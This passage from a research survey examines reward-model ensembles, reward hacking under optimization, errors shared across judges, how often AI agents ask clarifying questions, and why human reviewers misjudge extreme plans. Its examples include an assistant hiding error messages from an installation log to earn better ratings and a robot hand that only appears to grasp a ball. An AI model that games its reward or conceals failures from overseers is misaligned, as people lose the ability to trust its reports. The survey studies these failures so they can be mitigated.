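- The lowest score, which is a worst-case choice.
- The mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose four models score a response 9 and the fifth scores it 4, while all five score another response 5. The first response has a mean of 8 and a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalized score is 6. It wins under the plain mean and the variance-penalized mean but loses under worst-case choice, because its lowest score is 4. If the fifth model had scored it −1, its penalized score would also be −1, and it would win only under the plain mean.

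Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. With best-of-*N* and up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, and the mean showed it only when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to eliminate overoptimization, and it made the final model considerably worse.

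However, much of the benefit came from averaging, which cancels independent errors without using the disagreement between models. With correct labels and best-of-*N*, all three rules improved the gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. The cautious rules must outperform the mean to show that disagreement itself is useful. Coste and colleagues found that they did, mainly with noisy labels and with PPO.

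Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human judgments, found a much smaller one. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of 64 Reddit summaries above a summary from the starting model.

| Scoring rule | 220 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 70.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 72.1% | 90.0% |
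| The same five, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% |
| The same five, lowest score | 72.7% | 88.3% |

Penalizing disagreement helped slightly with the small models and hurt slightly with the large ones. Giving the ensemble members different pretraining made much more difference. In reinforcement learning on the assistant task, with small reward models and a weak KL penalty, using a single reward model led to a score of −0.35 from the larger evaluator. Using the mean of five models with different pretraining led to 1.22, and using that mean minus the standard deviation led to only 0.64. All three did better with a stronger KL penalty, so the ensembles reduced overoptimization without eliminating it.

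*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also found no rule that clearly beat the plain mean. It tested six rules on school mathematics problems, with five reward models and 32 candidate answers. Using all five models helped modestly more than using one. The test was small, and the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so a real advantage over the mean could easily have gone unnoticed.

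The most favourable recent result comes from outside language models. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduced reward hacking (gaining reward in ways the designer did not want) by up to 93.6% in simple decision tasks and simulated robot control. The method gives a reward less weight when an ensemble disagrees about values or when human annotators disagree, so the figure does not measure the benefit of ensemble disagreement alone.

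Training methods may explain some of the mixed results. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a variance penalty helps only if the variance reflects what the models have not learned. The usual training method treats a barely preferred response the same as an overwhelmingly preferred one, which makes the models' confidence less accurate, so the paper recommends training on graded preferences. Better training could improve the estimates within an ensemble, but it would not add a hypothesis that no member has learned.

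### Errors that every model shares

Sometimes every reward model in an ensemble makes the same error, which is the clearest evidence against relying on disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors. After reinforcement learning on the assistant task, about half of the replies were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that states fewer facts has fewer chances to be wrong.

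These changes happened whether the language model was trained on the score from one reward model or the mean score from five with different pretraining. The human data contained at most a slight preference for some of these features, such as longer summaries, but training greatly exaggerated it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggested that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

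Evaluators can have the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used both a larger reward model trained on the same human data and a general-purpose language model that was not trained on those data. The language model detected more overoptimization. Researchers who check an ensemble with a model trained on the same data may therefore overestimate how well the ensemble works.

Afrin and Shihab give a simple model of why disagreement cannot reveal shared errors. Suppose each of *J* judges makes an error *c* + *u*, where *c* is the same for all judges and *u* is drawn independently for each judge. The variance of the mean score's error is Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*. The expected variance between the judges' scores is Var(*u*)(*J* − 1)/*J*, which does not depend on *c*.

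Suppose there are five judges, with Var(*c*) = 1 and Var(*u*) = 0.1. The mean's error has a variance of 1.02, but the variance of the judges' scores is only 0.08. If instead Var(*c*) = 0 and Var(*u*) = 5, the mean is about equally reliable, with an error variance of 1, but the variance of the scores is 4, which is 50 times as large. An agent that asked only when the variance of the scores exceeded 1 would almost never ask in the first case and would ask constantly in the second.

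An error that every judge shares cannot be detected from their scores alone. If every judge gives a response 8, its true quality might be 8, or it might be 3 with every judge overrating it by 5. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. Adding more judges does not help either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing against a growing ensemble converges on the behaviour that its average reward favours, which still reflects any bias the judges share.

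Shared errors are common even without optimization. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language models made the same mistakes when judging 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. If the average correlation between *J* judges' errors is ρ, their mean is as reliable as the mean of *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges. The correlation for these nine was 0.39, so they were as reliable as about 2.2 independent judges.

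*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product labels and found that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.34 would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's own tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

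These figures support the suspicion that ensembles with one architecture understate the range of possible values, since a model from a different family adds more than another from the same family. They do not show how much correlation remains under strong optimization. A search for high average scores is likely to select disproportionately for shared errors, because an error made by only one of five judges raises the average only a fifth as much as the same error made by all five.

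Optimization therefore seems to find both kinds of error. Some come from the quirks of one reward model, and an ensemble can detect them or average them away. Others come from tendencies that all the models learned, such as scoring lists higher, and these leave the agent confident. If realizability held, it would rule out large shared errors.

### Distance from familiar responses

Researchers have also measured how unusual a response is, which can reveal a risk even when every reward model scores the response highly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a second network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward.

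The test used best-of-*N* on school mathematics problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On a harder and more varied set of problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Choosing the most typical response without using the reward ended at 22.1%. Searching for high reward therefore lowered accuracy on the harder set, and most of the protection came from staying close to typical responses.

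This method would probably miss the problem in Eisenstein's experiment, where half of all replies became lists. It checks one response at a time, and a single list is not unusual, since about 8% of the replies in the assistant data were lists. The method would also penalize an excellent response for being original.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures how far an agent's overall behaviour has moved from that of a base policy. It assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of *r* under the base policy, and defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does. In one example, simulated cars stop indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

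The paper proves that if both rewards are measured in standard deviations and the proxy reward increases by *G*, the gain in true reward is at least (*G* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))/*r*. Here χ² measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. It is the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the base policy's, averaged over the actions the new policy takes, minus 1.

For a quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction *q* of plans, χ² is 1/*q* − 1. Suppose *r* = 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed. Choosing from the top half of plans then guarantees a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations, and choosing from the top tenth guarantees almost nothing. Choosing from the top hundredth could lose up to 4.1 standard deviations, though it would gain 2.1 if the two rewards were jointly normal.

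The guarantee covers every true reward with the given correlation, a far wider range of hypotheses than any ensemble contains, so it can allow for errors that five similar networks would all make. But covering so many hypotheses makes nearly every rare plan suspect. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this approach, in which the agent earns the proxy reward minus a penalty for distance. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens, so designers need some estimate of how well their proxy matches what people want.

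The most direct remedy is to check the true value of the responses that score highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for several search methods, true reward has at most one peak as the search gets longer. Its proposed method uses a sample of true rewards to find that peak and stops the search there. Gui and colleagues compare the average quality of the top-ranked responses with that of all responses, and limit the search if the top ones are worse.

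In one of their tests, a reward model saw answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked when the highest-scoring answer was picked from only four responses, and was six percentage points lower with 256. The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct less often than the average answer, so checking them would have revealed the problem even if every reward model had agreed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise stresses that a reward model must be reliable where optimization leads, and that accuracy on existing labels does not ensure this. Checking this requires correct labels for the highest-scoring responses. Mathematics problems have answer keys, but people have to supply the labels for most of what they value.

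## How often agents ask, and whether people can answer

People can check the plans an agent ranks highest only if it asks few enough questions for them to keep up and they can judge the plans it asks about. Most experiments have tested how well agents ask questions. They usually replace people with a program that knows the right answer, so they provide much less evidence about whether real people could judge an extreme plan.

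### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

An agent can ask about ambiguous cases before it meets them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built an agent that invents cases and asks about them before it acts. They illustrated the idea with a train that can either stay on its track or switch to another. If, in all past cases, either one track was empty or the current track had fewer people than the other, then "harm as few people as possible" and "never divert a train towards anyone" fit the data equally well. The two rules conflict only when the current track has more people than the other and the other isn't empty, which is rare, but an agent can invent such a case.

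Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. The agent learns a model of how the world behaves from recorded experience.
2. It uses this model to construct four kinds of hypothetical behaviour: the kind its reward models disagree about most, the kind they score highest, the kind they score lowest, and the kind least like anything labelled so far.
3. The user labels each step of this behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe, and the agent retrains its reward models on the labels.
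4. When the user is satisfied with the reward models, the agent starts to act on them.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. The example data contained neutral positions near the start and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. From these, the reward models predicted that positions beyond the goal would also be good. The first queries about high-scoring behaviour showed the user positions in that area, and the user labelled them neutral. Queries about high-scoring behaviour can catch an error that every reward model makes, while queries based on disagreement cannot.

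Reddy and colleagues used simulated users in three domains: this navigation task, recognizing handwritten digits, and a car-racing game observed through images. The users gave 4 labels per round of questions in the navigation task and about 200 in the racing game. In the baselines, users could label only behaviour that the agent had produced in the training environment, either by pursuing the current reward or by acting at random.

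ReQueST performed at least twice as well as the baselines. In the navigation task, it learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The baselines did not learn to recognize any, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But this test strongly favoured ReQueST, because the agents trained in one corner and then started in the opposite one, near a trap the baselines had rarely visited. In the digit task, the baselines similarly trained on the digits 5 to 9 and were tested on 0 to 4.

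When the training and test conditions matched, ReQueST had no advantage on these two tasks and sometimes did worse. Real experience already covered the relevant cases, so labels on invented ones were less useful. In the racing game, ReQueST still did better than the baselines, even though the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. This was mainly because the baselines rarely drove off the road and so had few unsafe examples to learn from.

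Asking about cases where the hypotheses disagreed was useful in the digit and navigation tasks. In the racing game, the agent's performance dropped most when it couldn't ask about low-scoring behaviour. Disagreement is therefore only one guide to what an agent should ask, and it seems to work best where the agent can estimate its uncertainty accurately.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the experiment with real people. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the agent could learn to simulate it. People then spent only 10 hours on feedback, drawing 700 curves that rated each moment of an imagined video. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard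 method, and most of those falls happened while the contractors were exploring. The agent was about as safe when Rahtz and colleagues removed every fall from the exploration data, so people could warn it about a danger it had never observed.

This is good evidence that people can teach an agent about danger in advance with little effort. But Rahtz and colleagues chose their queries by high and low predicted reward rather than by disagreement, and the queries were easy to judge because falling off a cliff is obviously bad. Reddy and colleagues' original experiments had already produced queries that would be hard to answer. In the racing game, searching freely for informative behaviour produced incomprehensible clips, so they restricted the search to behaviour that was possible under their world model. But in the navigation task, the agent needed the unrealistic queries to learn about the trap.

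### How often language-model agents ask

Agents built on language models now do long tasks for people whose instructions are often incomplete. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of such an agent. They rewarded each question by how much its answer raised the probability the model assigned to the user's true goal. Not asking earned zero, so a useless question was no better than asking nothing. The simulated user revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions, so that the model couldn't earn rewards with vague ones.

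They tested it with five different agents on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table gives the averages.

| Who asks the questions | Tasks completed | Questions per task | Total steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 | 24.6 |
| A larger model without this training | 23.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| The trained model | 27.3% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The untrained model asked twice as many questions as the trained one but gained nothing from them. About one in twenty of the trained model's steps was a question, and each additional completed task took about 32 questions. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success was highest at a moderate limit and levelled off or fell above it.

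Missing information also explained few of the agents' failures. The agent that Deng and colleagues studied most closely completed 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and only 18% when it had the user's full intentions from the start. Asking questions recovered nearly all of the performance lost to vague instructions, but most tasks were too hard for that agent even with full information.

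Other studies find that training can lead agents to ask fewer and better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to clarify software-engineering tasks by considering what mattered to the task and what a user was likely to know. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. In a test that mixed vague and complete instructions, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions about 86% of the vague ones and was right about whether to ask 84% of the time.

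Agents without such training vary widely in how often they ask. In *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, an automated judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, the judge found that agents asked too little in 26% of trials, but in 48% of the trials where they failed the task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), agents had to put an object in the right box after the researchers deleted the sorting rule. Some chose a box without asking for the rule, although they were allowed to ask.

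The largest of these studies, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran five models 20,160 times on versions of 48 tasks in which the goal, the context or a restriction was vague or absent. It also varied the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and context. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so it depends partly on ordinary engineering choices.

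An unclear goal lowered the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. An unclear restriction lowered it by only 2 points, but lowered the share of runs that obeyed the intended restrictions by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had received complete information, much of the unfinished work would have been done, but most of the violations would have remained.

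This is probably because an agent without a clear goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, whereas an agent that doesn't know about a restriction can finish the job without noticing a problem. The unknown restriction is an everyday example of Soares's worry about a dimension of value that nobody thought to mention. A low query rate could mean that the agent knows what people want, or that it is missing something its instructions also leave out.

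In real use, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of Anthropic's data posted by CFA UK. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports that Claude asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones, but that people oversee only 67% of the complex work, compared with 87% of the simple work. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in over 40%, but they also interrupt more often. People seem to rely more on the agent to raise problems as the work gets harder for them to follow.

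An agent can sometimes avoid asking a question by covering several possibilities. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list up to about five readings of a request with an answer to each. If a passage mentions a husband and a son, and the user asks "What is his name?", the model gives both names and explains which is which. This suits requests for information, but an agent usually cannot carry out five incompatible plans and let the user pick one afterwards.

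All these tasks involve ordinary ambiguity. The missing information was something like a sorting rule, which the user knew and could explain in a sentence. No agent searched through millions of plans for the strangest one that scored well. The studies show that agents can learn to ask rarely and usefully when instructions have gaps, but they don't measure how often an agent would have to ask if its own search kept producing new gaps, as the argument about strong optimization implies it would.

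### When people misjudge what they are shown

A reviewer who is reliable on ordinary plans can be unreliable on extreme ones. Suppose someone approves every good plan and one harmful plan in five. If 99% of the plans they see are good, only about 0.2% of the plans they approve will be harmful. If they instead review plans from a strong search, and only 10% of those are good, about 64% of the plans they approve will be harmful. This assumes that they judge strange plans as well as familiar ones, which is optimistic.

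People sometimes make mistakes because they see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows no errors, and the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

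Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know to fix it. Not trying is worth 0, and half of all attempts succeed. An assistant that leaves errors visible is worth 0 on average, and one that hides them is worth −0.5. But if the user thinks there is only a 10% chance that a clean log conceals a failure, they will rate a clean log at −0.6. The assistant that hides errors then gets an average rating of 2.2, and the one that leaves them visible gets 0. Hiding errors gets the higher rating unless the user puts the chance of a concealed failure above five in six.

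Lang and colleagues proved a general result about agents that learn from people who see only part of the situation. If the best-rated behaviour is not the best behaviour, it must either make people overestimate the agent more than the best behaviour would, as in the installation example, or sacrifice real value so that people underestimate the agent less. It can also do both. They compare the sacrifice to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

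Even an agent that knows exactly what people believe can't always learn what they value from their ratings. Suppose an assistant installs some software, and the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant added a command to hide errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, their ratings of the log depend only on the average value of the two. Values of 5 and 5 fit those ratings as well as values of 0 and 10, and more questions about logs can't distinguish them. An agent that asked whenever its hypotheses disagreed would keep asking about this without learning anything.

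In another of their examples, the user's feedback does contain enough information to work out the right values. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations. Agents that took the user's limited view into account found the best behaviour in three of them, although one of those successes was luck. Agents that assumed the user saw everything never found it.

People can also misunderstand an agent's behavior even when they see all of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, but evaluators watching the video thought it had succeeded and rewarded it. In their own theoretical example, a reviewer rates code and misses a security flaw. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any of the code, the ratings are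 compatible with any view about flaws, including that they are good.

One more example can fix this. Suppose the reviewer rates some valid code at 3 and similar code with an obvious flaw at −7. The agent can conclude that a flaw is worth −10 and apply this to the code whose flaw the reviewer missed. But it has to know that they missed it, or it might take the 3 they gave that code as evidence that this kind of flaw is harmless. Lang and Forré proved that ratings are enough to determine people's values if the agent knows what people believe about each example and the examples are varied enough. They suggested using large AI models to estimate those beliefs but did not test this.

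### When people have no settled answer

These examples assume that people have definite values and only lack information. Wei Dai questioned this assumption in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect people's values to be different. Even a well-aligned AI system might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development could not keep up.

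Rules sometimes give no clear answer in new situations. For example, the US Constitution did not clearly settle whether a president could use force against seceding states, and Abraham Lincoln had to decide anyway. By analogy, an agent that could redesign minds or societies might raise many such questions at once.

It is worse for an agent if a person has no settled view than if their answers are noisy. When answers vary randomly around what someone thinks, the agent can ask repeatedly and take the average. But without a settled view, the person's answers may depend on the wording or on which example came first, and the average will mostly reflect how the agent asked. The agent might still treat the answers as evidence, discard the hypotheses that contradict them, and become confident about something on which the person had no opinion before being asked.

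People may also have settled views that conflict with each other. A common argument about AI holds that if a system's values differ slightly from ours, extreme optimization will produce a world we consider worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *An even deeper atheism* that this argument also applies to people, since their values differ slightly too. Yudkowsky has argued that a future would be nearly worthless if people lost contact with reality, or if they never got bored and repeated one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith has friends who would happily accept such futures.

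Even views much closer to each other than those in Alexander's examples can lead to opposite extremes. Negative utilitarians differ from classical ones in caring only about reducing suffering. Yet with unlimited power, a negative utilitarian might remove all sentient life from the universe, where a classical utilitarian might fill it with bliss.

Many people hope that humans would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith called this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Even a person and their future self can disagree, since reading a book or falling in love may slightly change what they value.

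Carlsmith did not fully accept this bleak conclusion. The argument depends on how quickly similar values diverge under optimization, which nobody has established. Carlsmith also expected many people to produce a far better future than an AI system with arbitrary goals would. People's values may have diminishing returns, which would make extremes less attractive. If small differences between people's values matter little, small errors in an AI system's values may matter less than the usual argument suggests.

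Still, the argument suggests that asking someone may not be enough to settle an ambiguous plan. It hardly matters which sensible person the agent asks about an ordinary plan, but one person's answer about an extreme plan might eliminate the hypotheses that describe everyone else's values. The agent's remaining hypotheses could then all agree, even though people still disagreed as much as before.

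### What an agent can do about unreliable answers

Asking people about hypothetical plans in advance gives them time to think and lets them make mistakes without consequences. It has the best experimental support of the available remedies, from ReQueST and its successor. But it does not make a plan easier to understand, and a simulation does not help if it leaves out the harm. Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that users might be unable to evaluate an agent that managed a public transport system or a long course of drug treatment.

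For such cases, they suggested methods that break a hard judgment into easier ones. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on simpler tasks and use them to help evaluate harder ones. In iterated amplification, a person answers a difficult question by delegating parts of it to AI systems. Reddy and colleagues did not test either method with ReQueST. Some harms also appear only when the parts are combined. Each of the trading program's trades was ordinary on its own, but together they spelled out the code of a dangerous AI.

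Lang and colleagues would like people to be able to ask the AI system about things they cannot see. In the installation example, the user could ask whether any errors had been hidden. This would work if the system reliably reported what it knew, but they describe getting a system to do this as an unsolved problem.

An agent can also treat an unanswerable question as a reason not to act. Benjamin Plaut's *Generalization and caution agenda* recommends that an agent in an unfamiliar situation ask for help or take a safe fallback action, such as stopping. People don't need an opinion about every strange plan for this to work. If two people give conflicting answers, or one person's answer changes with the wording of the question, the agent can drop the plan and choose one that people understand.

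In the earlier example, 64% of the extreme plans that the reviewer approved were harmful. Suppose the reviewer can now answer "I can't tell", and gives that answer for 90% of the harmful plans they would have approved and half of the good ones. The harmful share of approved plans falls to about 26%, but the agent loses half of the good plans.

The evidence for this approach is mostly theoretical, such as the guarantees that Plaut and colleagues proved for agents with a mentor. Lang and colleagues mention acting conservatively only as a direction for future work. The approach also requires a safe fallback, and stopping halfway through a surgical operation or a bank transfer may not be safe. Above all, it protects people only from plans they know they cannot judge. For example, a user who sees a clean installation log has no reason to answer "I can't tell".
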